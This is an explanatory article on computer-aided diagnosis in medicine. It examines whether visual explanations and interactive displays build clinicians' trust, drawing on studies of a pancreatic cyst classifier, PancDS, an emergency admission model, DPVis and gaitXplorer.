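# Visual analytics for computer-aided diagnosis, and whether visual aids build clinicians' trust

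## Computer-aided diagnosis and why clinicians doubt it

Computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) is software that proposes a diagnosis or marks suspicious regions for a clinician, who makes the final decision. Most CAD systems work on medical images, such as mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of skin, and computed tomography (CT) or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. Others work on laboratory values and patient records. Modern systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit thousands of cases with known diagnoses. The resulting calculation usually has too many steps for anyone to follow, so the clinician gets a result without the reasons for it.

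Many clinicians are wary of diagnostic software that gives no reasons for its output, so researchers have built visual aids to supply them. Some are interactive graphics that let a clinician examine the model or its data, an approach called visual analytics. Others colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, or show similar past cases beside the new one. Researchers generally hope these aids will increase trust in the software and improve diagnoses, but a good display does not guarantee either.

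### What the software does

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, distinguishes detection software from diagnostic software. Detection software directs attention to places in an image that may be abnormal, for instance by circling possible nodules (small round spots) on a lung scan. Diagnostic software also assesses the likelihood, type, severity or stage of disease. The FDA's example of a diagnostic system marks lung nodules on a CT scan and gives the clinician a probability of malignancy for each one.

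Radiologists probably most want an explanation when a system gives a malignancy score for a nodule they had already noticed. They can check a circle on an image by looking inside it, but a score of 0.8 gives them nothing further to look at.

Clinicians also see the software's output at different stages. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guide for manufacturers who test detection software, describes two arrangements. With a second reader, the clinician first interprets the image alone, then sees the output and may revise the interpretation. With concurrent reading, the output is available from the start. Triage software works earlier than either. It may move urgent-looking scans up the queue or, in an example the FDA gives, pick out normal MRI scans that no clinician then needs to read. Only the second-reader arrangement leaves a record of what the clinician thought before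 seeing the output. If triage software removes a scan from the queue, no clinician is there to see an explanation.

Researchers test whether software helps through reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without the aid. In the strictest version, every reader reads every case both ways, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers don't remember the images. These studies often report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the reader calls diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the reader calls healthy. A reader who calls everyone diseased has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure means much alone. Researchers often add diseased cases to keep the study to a manageable size, but the FDA warns that this makes readers behave differently than they do in the clinic.

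Doubts about CAD are older than today's models. About fifteen years after detection software won US approval, Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote in SPIE's *Developing personalized decision support tools in radiology* that its clinical usefulness was one of the most controversial issues in radiology. Radiologists' accuracy often improved with the software, but some studies found no effect or even harm. In her own pilot with six radiologists and 20 mammograms, she estimated that a conventional second reader would raise average sensitivity from 85.7% to 89.3%. She also noted that radiologists differ in whether they accept or reject imperfect advice. A clinician who knew exactly how the software worked could still have all these doubts about whether it helps.

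### Two kinds of model, and the numbers they give

Older systems, and some current ones, rely on features that engineers choose in advance. These are measurements of a lesion, such as its diameter, average brightness or edge roughness, and sometimes the patient's age and sex. A classifier then combines the features to assign the lesion to a category.

A decision tree is a classifier that anyone can read. It sorts cases using a series of questions (is the nodule wider than 8 mm? is its edge irregular?), and each path through the questions ends in a label. Single trees tend to fit the quirks of their training cases, so a random forest combines hundreds of them. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training cases, and the feature used in each question comes from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and a vote among them is usually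 more accurate than any single tree. However, a forest is harder to interpret because a doctor can't follow hundreds of trees, although the features keep their familiar names.

A convolutional neural network works directly from an image's pixels and doesn't need a list of measurements. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, producing a map of where a simple pattern such as an edge occurs. The next layer does the same to those maps, and so on, until the later layers respond to larger arrangements of texture and shape. The filters are not chosen by a person but learned during training, when the program adjusts their numbers little by little to reduce its errors on labelled images. A large network has millions of these numbers, none of which has a clinical name.

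Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe this as a move from designed features to learned ones. They add that the move alone did not make models generalize from one hospital to another.

Both kinds of model can give each possible diagnosis a class probability between 0 and 1, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If 500 trees vote on a lung nodule, with 310 votes for "benign", 150 for "primary cancer" and 40 for "metastasis", the class probabilities are 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08. A neural network instead computes a raw score $z$ for each diagnosis and converts the scores to probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

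Such a number is easy to overinterpret. In the example, "benign" has the highest score, but the two cancers together have 0.38, and a hospital that investigates every nodule with a combined cancer score above 0.2 would still call the patient back. Clinicians can take 0.62 to mean that 62 of 100 similar nodules are benign only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and found that they match (this is called calibration). They also can't tell from the score how the network reached it. The network could have relied on the nodule's smooth edge, or on a label in the corner of the film that is common at a hospital with healthier patients.

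### The hypothesis behind visual aids

Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 interfaces that explain models for medical diagnosis. They start from the usual argument that medical professionals lack trust in AI models, which slows adoption, and that explanations should raise that trust. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of AI explanations with cardiovascular staff, lists missing explanations among the primary barriers to clinical use. Model builders have mostly not acted on this. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found any form of explanation in only 18.8% of the studies it covered. Dmitriev, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analytics of a Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Pancreatic Lesions*, complained that researchers often judge CAD by its final accuracy and so understand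 little about how it reaches its decisions.

The hypothesis has four steps, each of which can fail separately: clinicians are sceptical because the software's reasoning is hidden, a visual aid shows them that reasoning, seeing it makes them trust the software more, and this trust leads them to make better decisions.

Take the cause of the scepticism. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of trust among clinicians and patients. Ten of them tied trust to the system's ability to explain its outputs. But many found that physicians did not want an engineer's account of the algorithm. They wanted to know what data it had learned from and how its makers had tested it. Eight studies found that physicians were readier to trust a system that professionals in their own field had validated, and six that it had to save time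 or reduce workload. In one, ear, nose and throat specialists cared more about efficiency than about accuracy or understanding the algorithm. A heatmap answers none of these wishes. (The counts are rough. The search dates from March 2024, and no two of the studies defined trust in the same way.)

Five studies in the same review found that physicians trusted a system more when it matched their clinical judgement. This is understandable but a little worrying, because a second opinion is most useful when it differs from the first. However, at least two studies found that explanations mattered more when the physician and the system disagreed.

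Clinicians do say they want explanations when surveyed on the subject. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study in acute care, found that 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. The paper presents this 32-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. That conclusion seems too strong, because the two survey items measure different things, and clinicians who agree that understanding would help may not trust a system more after seeing an actual explanation. One nurse in the study rated their trust in AI at 50% and described working through the reasoning again regardless.

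The aid may also fail to show the model's reasoning. Most explanation methods are post hoc, meaning that they are applied to a model after it has been trained, and their explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what the model computed. In an imaging example from *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a display highlights an area in which a doctor recognises a kidney, but the doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists instability and poor fidelity among the failings of current methods, and warns that these methods can add to the model's own uncertainty.

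Even a faithful display may leave clinicians' trust unchanged. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations raised clinicians' trust when they were clear, concise and clinically relevant, but had no effect or lowered it when they were confusing or demanded too much effort. Mertz and colleagues cite the same two studies inconsistently, in one passage as showing that explanation increases trust and in another as showing that it does not. One of the two found no improvement, as its title makes clear (*Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support*). A fall in trust can be the right result, for example when the display reveals that the model responded to a label on the film.

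More trust does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is how far the advice changes what the clinician decides. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could also increase trust in wrong recommendations. Clinicians may then follow bad advice more readily and become less accurate. Software can also help a clinician catch a lesion they would have missed, even if they trust the software no more than before.

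### Explanation or validation

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case for asking for proof that medical software works instead of explanations, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept, according to Cinà and colleagues, that explanations can be useful for understanding a model's general behaviour. But they see little value in explanations for a single patient, because the user often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. They argue that thorough testing across many different populations should justify the software's use.

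McCoy and colleagues argued in the same year that medicine already accepts black boxes, since doctors prescribe some drugs that trials show to work but whose mechanism nobody knows. *To explain or not to explain?* collects further objections: clinicians may mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause, and some experimental evidence suggests that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Babic and colleagues, in an article that the trade news site HealthExec summarised, concluded that requiring AI to be explainable seldom helps health professionals understand it. They made an exception for decisions where people are owed a fair procedure. There they would use a model simple enough to read from the outset, even if it was somewhat less accurate, rather than add an explanation to an opaque one.

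Cinà and colleagues answer seven such criticisms in turn. Their main reply is that every system should undergo rigorous evaluation whether or not it explains itself, so there is no need to choose between the two. Trials are also slow and expensive, their patients may not resemble those in the clinic, and their results go out of date. A model may become less reliable when its input data change, or may rely on a spurious correlation. An explanation might let someone notice these problems, sometimes early enough to discard the model before a trial begins. They answer the comparison with drugs by pointing to radiography machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the operator has to know how the machine can fail. This is a good argument for training but a weaker one for explaining every output, since a radiographer can learn a machine's general failure modes once.

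They concede more about the single patient than their title suggests. They argue that Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism applies mostly to images, where one pixel means nothing by itself. But in a patient record, a model can single out blood glucose or body mass index, and a clinician can judge whether that makes sense. Most CAD works on images, though, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to about heatmaps on scans.

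Nobody in this dispute thinks an explanation can replace testing. According to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute report on one of her talks, Ghassemi wants explanations used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Cinà and colleagues want that too. The remaining dispute is over whether a clinician with one patient's image on the screen should see an explanation next to the answer.

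Baydili and colleagues argue that high accuracy on past cases does not establish that a diagnostic system is useful. The evidence they ask for includes prospective testing in new patients and studies of clinicians working with the software. By that standard, a visual aid needs to be tested in a reader study like any other component, and it would fail if clinicians liked it but diagnosed no better with it.

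## A pancreatic cyst classifier taken apart

Dmitriev and colleagues (online 2019, print 2021) applied several kinds of visual aid to one CAD system, which sorts pancreatic cysts into four types. They examined the system's class probabilities and the image features it had learned, compared those features with what a radiologist looked at, and tested a display of other cases. The system combines a random forest and a neural network in a step simple enough to do by hand.

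### Why the type of cyst matters

A pancreatic cyst is a pocket of fluid in the pancreas. Doctors often find one on a scan for another complaint. *Differential Diagnosis for Pancreatic Cysts in CT Scans Using Densely-Connected Convolutional Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2018) cites a rate of up to 16% among people screened. Some cysts develop into pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common pancreatic cancer. Arie Kaufman, a co-author of the cyst study, noted in Stony Brook AI Institute's *Using Virtual Reality and Machine Learning to Improve the Pancreatic Cancer Prognosis* that fewer than 10% of patients with pancreatic cancer survive five years.

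Li and colleagues count two of the four common cyst types as precursors of pancreatic cancer. These are the intraductal papillary mucinous neoplasm (IPMN), which grows inside the pancreatic ducts, and the mucinous cystic neoplasm (MCN). They class the serous cystic neoplasm (SCN) and the solid pseudopapillary neoplasm (SPN) as benign because these rarely or never lead to pancreatic cancer. According to *Preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cystic neoplasm subtypes on computed tomography radiomics*, patients whose IPMN or MCN has high malignant potential mostly need surgery or lifelong follow-up, while doctors can leave an SCN alone unless it causes symptoms. If a radiologist confuses the types, the patient may have unnecessary major surgery or be left with an untreated cyst that later becomes cancer.

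Estimates of the cancer risk vary widely. Lee, Jesry and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cyst Management*, give a risk of malignancy between 33% and 85% for IPMNs. In a study that Dargan reported for the Radiological Society of North America, only 138 of 3,604 patients with incidental cysts of any type (3.8%) developed ductal adenocarcinoma, 21 of them more than a year after the cyst diagnosis. The higher range probably comes from cysts that surgeons removed because they already looked worrying.

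Identifying the type of a pancreatic cyst from a CT scan is hard even for specialists. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two physicians, each with more than ten years of experience in abdominal imaging, reached 67–70% accuracy on 130 cysts.

They also give a much lower figure, 48.1%, for manual reading of the scans in their own 206 patients. This appears to be the share of operated patients who turned out to have a precursor cyst, not the accuracy of radiologists who tried to tell four types apart. All 206 patients had surgery because doctors suspected a malignant cyst. Pathologists then found 64 IPMNs, 35 MCNs, 66 SCNs and 41 SPNs, and Li and colleagues counted all 107 benign cysts as misdiagnosed. The other 99 make up 48.1% of the group. Patients whose cysts radiologists had recognised as harmless would mostly have avoided surgery, and so would not be in the group. Gorris,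 Hoogenboom and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for the management of pancreatic diseases*, nevertheless repeat 48% as the radiologists' accuracy. The 67–70% figure is the better baseline for judging the software.

### A forest and a network

Dmitriev, Kaufman and colleagues introduced the classifier in *Classification of Pancreatic Cysts in Computed Tomography Images Using a Random Forest* (2017). The forest's inputs include the patient's age and sex, the cyst's average brightness on the scan, and shape measures such as its volume, surface area and convexity. Shape helps classify cysts because some are smooth, some have lobes and others are irregular.

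Age and sex can be as useful for diagnosis as anything on the scan. SPNs, for instance, typically occur in young women. A forest can learn that pattern from the age and sex in patients' records, but a network that receives only pixels doesn't have this information.

The network analyses the cyst's fine texture, which the measurements leave out. Li and colleagues point out the practical drawback that someone must first outline the cyst precisely, and some cysts are only a few millimetres wide. Cropping to the outline also removes the surrounding pancreas, whose shape may have changed because of inflammation, and a small cyst may contain little texture to analyse.

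The 2017 team tested the classifier on 134 patients by 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The classifier was right for 112 of the 134 patients, an accuracy of 83.6%. With so few patients, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

Cross-validation also doesn't show how well the classifier would do at another hospital. Kaufman told the Stony Brook AI Institute that Johns Hopkins Hospital provided his group's initial set of scans, so the training and test patients probably all came from there. Gorris and colleagues call the result promising because experienced abdominal radiologists reach at most 70%, but those radiologists read different patients' scans, and a different mix of easy and hard cysts could explain part of the gap.

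Li and colleagues offer an indirect check on the network half. They trained a conventional network, similar in design to the 2017 one, on their 206 patients. It received the whole pancreas instead of an outlined cyst, and no age or sex. Its results for each cyst type add up to 130 correct answers, or 63%. Their own network, which has many more connections between its layers, got 150 right (72.8%). They expected age and sex to improve this further, especially for SPNs. The patients differed from those in the 2017 study, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 63% and 83.6% comes from the forest, but its contribution may well have been large.

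### Combining the two sets of probabilities

The forest and the network each give four class probabilities, one for every cyst type. The 2017 classifier joins them by what its abstract calls a Bayesian combination. In the simplest rule of this kind, let $y$ be the cyst type, $a$ the measurements and $b$ the texture. If $a$ and $b$ are independent of each other once the type is known, Bayes' rule gives

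$$P(y \mid a, b) \propto \frac{P(y \mid a)\,P(y \mid b)}{P(y)}$$

where $P(y)$ is the prior, meaning how common each type is before anyone examines the scan. If the four types are equally common, the prior makes no difference. The rule is then to multiply the two probabilities for each type and rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Here is the calculation for an invented cyst:

| | IPMN | MCN | SCN | SPN |
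|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Network | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Rescaled (divided by 0.34) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The forest alone would have classified the cyst as IPMN, but the network changes the result to another type. Both are precursor types, and together they receive 0.97, so the difference between the forest and the network hardly affects the decision about whether to keep monitoring this cyst.

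Multiplying the two models' probabilities can also hide a strong prediction by one of them. Suppose the network assigns 0.80 to SPN, 0.05 to IPMN, 0.05 to MCN and 0.10 to SCN, while the forest, perhaps because the patient is an elderly man, assigns 0.01 to SPN, 0.60 to IPMN, 0.20 to MCN and 0.19 to SCN. IPMN then wins with a final probability of 0.45, and SPN gets 0.12. IPMN may be the right answer, but a radiologist would surely want to know that the texture strongly suggested SPN, which the final probability doesn't show.

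One of the rule's two weak points is the prior. If half the training cysts were IPMNs, a fifth MCNs, a fifth SCNs, and a tenth SPNs, both models' outputs would already reflect those frequencies, and simply multiplying their outputs would count the frequencies twice. Dividing by the prior, as the formula requires, raises the value for MCN in the table from 0.53 to 0.71.

The other is the assumption that the models' evidence is independent. When two models each favour one type over another by 0.8 to 0.2, multiplication turns this into 0.94 to 0.06, which is correct if the assumption holds. But the forest's brightness measurements and the network's texture come from the same pixels, so some of their agreement may be a single clue counted twice, which would make the combined probability of the favoured type too high.

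### The four analyses

The abstract of the visual analytics study lists four analyses of this two-part system but does not report their results. Readers can still work out what each analysis could reveal.

The forest's class probabilities distinguish a cyst on which nearly all the trees agree from one on which the vote is almost tied. Printing only the winning label hides this difference. Plotting the probabilities for many patients at once can also show which cyst types the forest tends to confuse. If radiologists also find those types hard to tell apart, the errors are at least understandable, but they may still be dangerous, since confusing an IPMN with an SCN can change the treatment.

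Dmitriev and colleagues studied the "semantical meaning" of the network's learned features, or whether they correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a wall dividing the cyst or a fleck of calcium. A common method is to collect the image patches to which one filter responds most strongly and ask a specialist what they have in common. But specialists are good at finding patterns, so they may name the calcium in every patch when the filter was responding to the sharp edge around it, and sharp edges can have other causes.

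For the third analysis, the researchers used an eye tracker, which records where a person looks, to learn which parts of the image help a radiologist reach a diagnosis. They wanted to compare these parts quantitatively with the features behind the network's decision. A close match would suggest that the network uses evidence a radiologist would accept.

A poor match would be harder to interpret. If the network received only the outlined cyst, as in 2017, it could not have used anything outside the outline. Radiologists also look at surrounding structures such as the main pancreatic duct, and widening of that duct was a key risk factor for cancer in the study Dargan reported. A mismatch could therefore come from how engineers prepared the images rather than from a flaw in what the network learned.

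CT poses a further difficulty because a scan is a stack of slices that the radiologist scrolls through, so a record of gaze has to include the slice as well as the position on the screen. Anikina, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2026) studied eye tracking in pancreatic imaging in *Visual Search Patterns in 3D Pancreatic Imaging*, but there is still very little research on eye tracking in 3D scans.

Finally, Dmitriev and colleagues turned from the model to its users and evaluated the "effects and benefits" of adding a case-based visual aid to the CAD system in a second-reader setting. Seeing other patients' cysts could help a radiologist check the system's diagnosis. If the system classifies a new cyst as MCN but the MCNs on display look nothing like it, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the classification.

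This part of the study bears most directly on whether visual aids help, but the abstract does not give the number of readers, the number of cases or the change in accuracy, so it can't count as evidence for or against the aid. A convincing test would compare CAD with and without the aid, since any improvement might otherwise come from the class probabilities alone. It would also count the wrong diagnoses that readers corrected separately from the correct ones they changed to wrong ones, because a reader who fixes five mistakes and makes five new ones has relied heavily on the system with no change in accuracy.

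### From classifier to workstation

Several of the same researchers later built a full diagnostic display, which they describe in *3D Virtual Pancreatography* (Jadhav, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022). They say that radiologists ordinarily inspect flat slices along the scanner's axes, which often don't show the relevant features clearly. Their system automatically finds and outlines the pancreas and its lesions, traces the pancreatic duct with some help from the user, and sorts the lesions into the same four types. The radiologist can then examine the scan in several 2D and 3D views.

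Automatic outlining removes the most laborious step of the 2017 method but adds a new source of error, since a bad outline would distort the shape measurements and crop the texture in the wrong place. A radiologist who sees the outline drawn on the scan could notice the mistake. Unlike an explanation of the network, this display lets the radiologist judge the anatomy directly, whatever the classifier's output. Showing the duct also restores some of the context that a tightly cropped cyst lacks.

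Jadhav and colleagues had expert radiologists evaluate the system. In an interview with the Stony Brook AI Institute, Kaufman said the technology had "proved to be successful" for diagnosing pancreatic cancer, but he gave no figures. He worked on virtual colonoscopy, a 3D view of the colon made from scans, before turning to the pancreas. He said he tries conventional techniques first and regards machine learning as an additional tool.

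### Pancreatic CAD in 2025 and 2026

Testing of pancreatic cyst models has improved since the 2017 classifier. Gorris and colleagues listed nine models in 2020, including that classifier and Li and colleagues' network, and recorded only internal validation for all nine. Lee and colleagues, who searched the literature in March 2025, found 31 studies of AI for pancreatic cysts, ten of which (32.3%) had tested their model on an independent group of patients. Only three studies were prospective, and none was a randomised trial.

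Nine of the 31 studies tried to tell cyst types apart, as the 2017 classifier does. Their accuracies ranged from 72% to 98.5%, on groups of 28 to 314 patients. The highest scores don't establish the state of the art, because some of these models only had to separate two types, and a very high score on a small group may not hold up with more patients. Seven studies in the whole review compared a model with clinicians. The model did better overall in four and about equally well in three.

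Lee and colleagues also discuss how much performance a hospital might give up for a readable model. They compare two systems that separate SCNs from MCNs, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A neural network using MRI reached 0.97. A logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted features such as cyst size and central scarring, reached 0.932 on CT. Lee and colleagues suggest that the regression may suit clinics better because doctors can follow how each feature affects the result. The two models used different scans, so the gap of 0.04 doesn't measure how much performance is lost by choosing a readable model, but the regression's score does show that such a model can do well on this task.

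The most thorough recent test, on a related problem, is *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that distinguishes ductal adenocarcinoma from mass-forming pancreatitis, an inflammation that produces a lump resembling a tumour. Of patients who have surgery for suspected cancer of this kind, 15–20% turn out to have a benign condition, most often this inflammation.

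PancDS resembles the cyst classifier in design. It combines patient data (such as age, sex and a blood marker for cancer), features calculated from the image, and a neural network. It adjusts the weight of each source for each patient rather than applying one fixed rule. The overall AUC was 0.936 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.881 at four others. The AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.714 for the calculated image features and from 0.911 to 0.808 for the network, but rose from 0.762 to 0.782 for patient data alone. This is some support for including age, sex and blood tests, as the 2017 team did with age and sex.

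Wang and colleagues then ran PancDS on 151 consecutive patients between January and October 2025. Its accuracy was 94.7%, but a program that always answered "cancer" would have scored 90.1%, because 136 of the patients had cancer. PancDS recognised 134 of the 136 cancers but only 9 of the 15 cases of pancreatitis. Two of the 11 patients it classified as benign had cancer, so a benign prediction would be weak grounds for cancelling an operation, although Wang and colleagues call these predictions highly reliable. This part of the study also tested the model alone, so it doesn't show how clinicians would use it.

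For that, they ran a reader study with nine radiologists at three levels of experience.

| Radiologists | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with PancDS | Wrong answers corrected (share of all readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 76.4% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
| Intermediate | 65.8% | 74.5% | 11.2% |
| Junior | 63.3% | 72.1% | 12.7% |

After the advice, between 1.5% and 3.9% of readings changed from right to wrong, but more changed from wrong to right. The radiologists improved almost entirely by recognising pancreatitis more often, with no significant change in how many cancers they caught. Wang and colleagues call PancDS a "diagnostic equalizer". It narrowed the gap between junior and senior readers from 13 points to 8.5, although juniors using it were still less accurate than seniors without it.

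These gains would probably shrink in a clinic. In every group, accuracy lies exactly halfway between the scores for the two diseases, which implies that half the test cases were pancreatitis. Among the consecutive patients of 2025, only about one in ten cases was. If junior readers recognised each disease at the same rates in that population, their accuracy would improve by about 3 points instead of nearly 9.

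Wang and colleagues also produced heatmaps, which were brightest over the lesions, and concluded that the model's activation "mirrored radiologists' diagnostic focus". The heatmaps are weak evidence for this because the network uses an outline of the lesion to concentrate its processing there, so the brightness is partly a product of the design. The readers' improvement also cannot be attributed to the heatmaps, because the study compared unaided reading with assistance from PancDS as a whole and did not test that assistance with and without a heatmap.

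## Interactive displays for questioning a model

Interactive displays let clinicians follow up on questions about a diagnosis that can't be answered from a static heatmap. For example, a radiologist may wonder whether the model would have given the same answer without the region the heatmap highlights, or whether it often makes a particular mistake in older patients.

The user can select a patient and see which inputs mattered most for that prediction. They can also change an input and run the model again, for instance raising the age of a patient with a pancreatic cyst from 25 to 70 to see whether the predicted cyst type changes. Comparing groups, such as patients the model classified correctly and those it didn't, can show where the errors cluster. Looking at the whole model as well as single cases helps the user judge whether an odd explanation for one patient is a fluke or, if it recurs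 for 300 patients, something the model has learned.

### Finding faults in an admission model

*A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) describes such a display for a binary classifier, a model that chooses between two labels. The classifier predicts whether an emergency department will admit a patient to hospital or send them home. Preparing a bed takes about two hours, so an early prediction could shorten the wait. The model's only inputs are whether doctors ordered each of 398 drugs. It doesn't make diagnoses, but the same method works for diagnostic models with yes-or-no inputs.

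The display starts from instance-level explanations, which each cover a single prediction. Let $v$ be the set of medicines a patient received and $L(v)$ the label the model predicts. An explanation is a small set of medicines $e$ whose removal changes the label:

$$L(v \setminus e) \neq L(v)$$

To find $e$, an algorithm removes one medicine at a time, always choosing the one whose removal changes the model's score most, until the label flips. Take an invented patient who received three drugs and has a score of 0.80, in a model that predicts admission above 0.53:

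| Medicine removed | Score after first removal | Score after second removal (vancomycin already gone) |
|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin (antibiotic) | 0.60 | – |
| Sodium chloride (saline drip) | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Ondansetron (for nausea) | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Removing vancomycin has the largest effect, but the prediction is still admission, with a score of 0.60. Removing the saline drip (sodium chloride) as well lowers the score to 0.48 and changes the prediction to "sent home". The explanation for the predicted admission is therefore vancomycin plus sodium chloride.

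The algorithm never adds medicines, because an unrelated drug with a strong effect could outweigh everything the patient received. If no removal flips the label, the explanation is the patient's whole list of medicines. The method does not need access to the model's internal calculations, so it works for both neural networks and random forests. As a result, the explanation describes what would have changed the answer but does not show how the model computed it.

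The display then puts all patients with the same explanation in one row. Each row shows the number of patients, how many predictions were right and wrong, and an odds ratio. If the hospital admitted 60 of a row's 100 patients and sent 40 home, their odds of admission are 60/40, or 1.5. If it admitted 28 of every 100 other patients, their odds are 28/72, or about 0.39. Dividing the row's odds by the other patients' odds gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. A ratio near 1 means that the hospital admitted the group about as often as everyone else, so the explanation is a poor guide to admission. The user can open individual patients' records from any row.

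Krause and colleagues used the display on a neural network with an AUC of 0.80. Some rows made medical sense, such as those linking vancomycin, which treats infections, to admission and ibuprofen to going home. But the most common explanation was sodium chloride, which doctors mostly give to hydrate patients or deliver other drugs. The model relied on it and was often wrong. Another weak row was a contrast medium given before a scan, which shows that a doctor was looking for something but not what the scan found. A better model couldn't recover the scan result from a list of drugs, so the team needed different data.

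Krause and colleagues collected records from 154,580 patients and added the final diagnosis to the model's inputs. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.88, but the display showed that diagnoses had replaced medicines in nearly all the explanations. Doctors settle the diagnosis at about the time they decide on admission, so it comes too late to save a two-hour wait. The team concluded that the "labels are leaking", meaning that the inputs already contained the answer. The largest group was 2,619 patients with the diagnosis "Unspecified", and the hospital had admitted about 80% of them. The team learned that an earlier policy had let doctors omit the diagnosis when they admitted someone, so a missing diagnosis was partly a record of the decision the model was supposed to predict.

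The new data also listed no medicines for about half the test patients (62,776 people), yet the hospital had admitted 18% of them, close to the 20% for all patients. Krause and colleagues suspected a recording error. Without these patients, the AUC of the medicine-only model returned to 0.80.

They judged the medicine-only model more useful in practice, despite its lower score. This seems right given when the hospital needs the prediction, although they didn't measure whether the model shortened waiting times. But the method is seriously limited for CAD because it needs features with names that people understand, and the pixels of a scan don't have such names.

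### Learning to read DPVis

Displays that show more of a model take longer to learn. *DPVis* (Kwon, Anand and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for clinical researchers who study how chronic diseases develop over years. The tool displays a hidden Markov model, which assigns each patient visit to one of a few states. The model learns from the measurements what each state looks like and how likely patients are to move between states.

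The researchers used DPVis on 559 people who had developed type 1 diabetes, with a model of 11 states based on three antibodies that can appear before the disease. Most people followed one of three routes to diagnosis. But the researchers also noticed that the model had placed some people in a state without antibodies at every visit. A search found 11 of them, and their individual records suggested either a measurement error at the last visit or a form of diabetes whose causes the data didn't capture. Being able to move from the whole model to single cases was useful here because 11 people are easy to miss in a summary of 559.

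Kwon and colleagues interviewed nine clinical researchers, five of them practising doctors, about DPVis. The interviewees liked that they could see everyone at once while singling out one person, and that they could define subgroups without writing code. They also found DPVis hard to learn. One understood each view separately but didn't know where to look to find out what the states meant. Others said that users needed to know something about hidden Markov models, and that the display might mislead people who didn't.

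All nine said they understood DPVis after four workshops over about a year. Two of the developers operated the software while the clinical researchers interpreted what they saw. This may be reasonable for a research group, but a radiologist with a queue of scans does not have a year to learn the software or developers to operate it.

### Highlighted gait curves

In *Trustworthy Visual Analytics in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Rind, Unglaube and colleagues (2022) asked clinicians to judge a model's explanations patient by patient. The patients were children with cerebral palsy, a group of disorders that often affect walking. Cameras and force plates record each child walking through a laboratory, and clinicians read the results as curves of joint angles and forces over one walking cycle. A neural network trained on data from 355 affected legs sorts each leg into one of four walking patterns.

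The gaitXplorer display draws the child's gait curves in the clinicians' usual layout and uses stronger colour for the stretches that most influenced the network's output. It identifies these stretches with Grad-CAM, a method better known for making heatmaps of images. Clinicians can also overlay the average curve of any patient group on the child's curve.

Two gait specialists examined both legs of eight patients. They found the highlighted regions plausible for six legs and suspicious for eight, and disagreed about the remaining two. The researchers had chosen patients whose left leg the network had classified correctly, but did not tell the specialists this. The specialists still found the highlighted regions suspicious for four of those eight left legs.

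Much of the suspicion concerned a pattern called true equinus, which clinicians recognise mainly by the angle of the ankle. The network relied more on the knee and hip, which were enough to separate this pattern from the other three. The clinicians had expected it to use all the pattern's characteristic features, but a classifier only needs enough information to tell the categories apart. Mostly ignoring the ankle might still be a fault, since the network could fail on a child whose knee moves unusually, but the study didn't test that.

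Missing highlights damaged the clinicians' confidence more than unexpected ones. The clinicians found every explanation for another pattern, jump gait, plausible, and those explanations highlighted much larger regions than the others. A display that highlights more could therefore seem more trustworthy simply because it usually includes whatever the clinician is looking for.

When using gaitXplorer, the senior clinician read the curves while ignoring the colours, decided on a pattern, and only then compared the highlights with his own reasoning. This sensible approach is close to a second-reader arrangement, and it keeps the explanation from influencing the clinician's first opinion.

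### One tumour, several explanations

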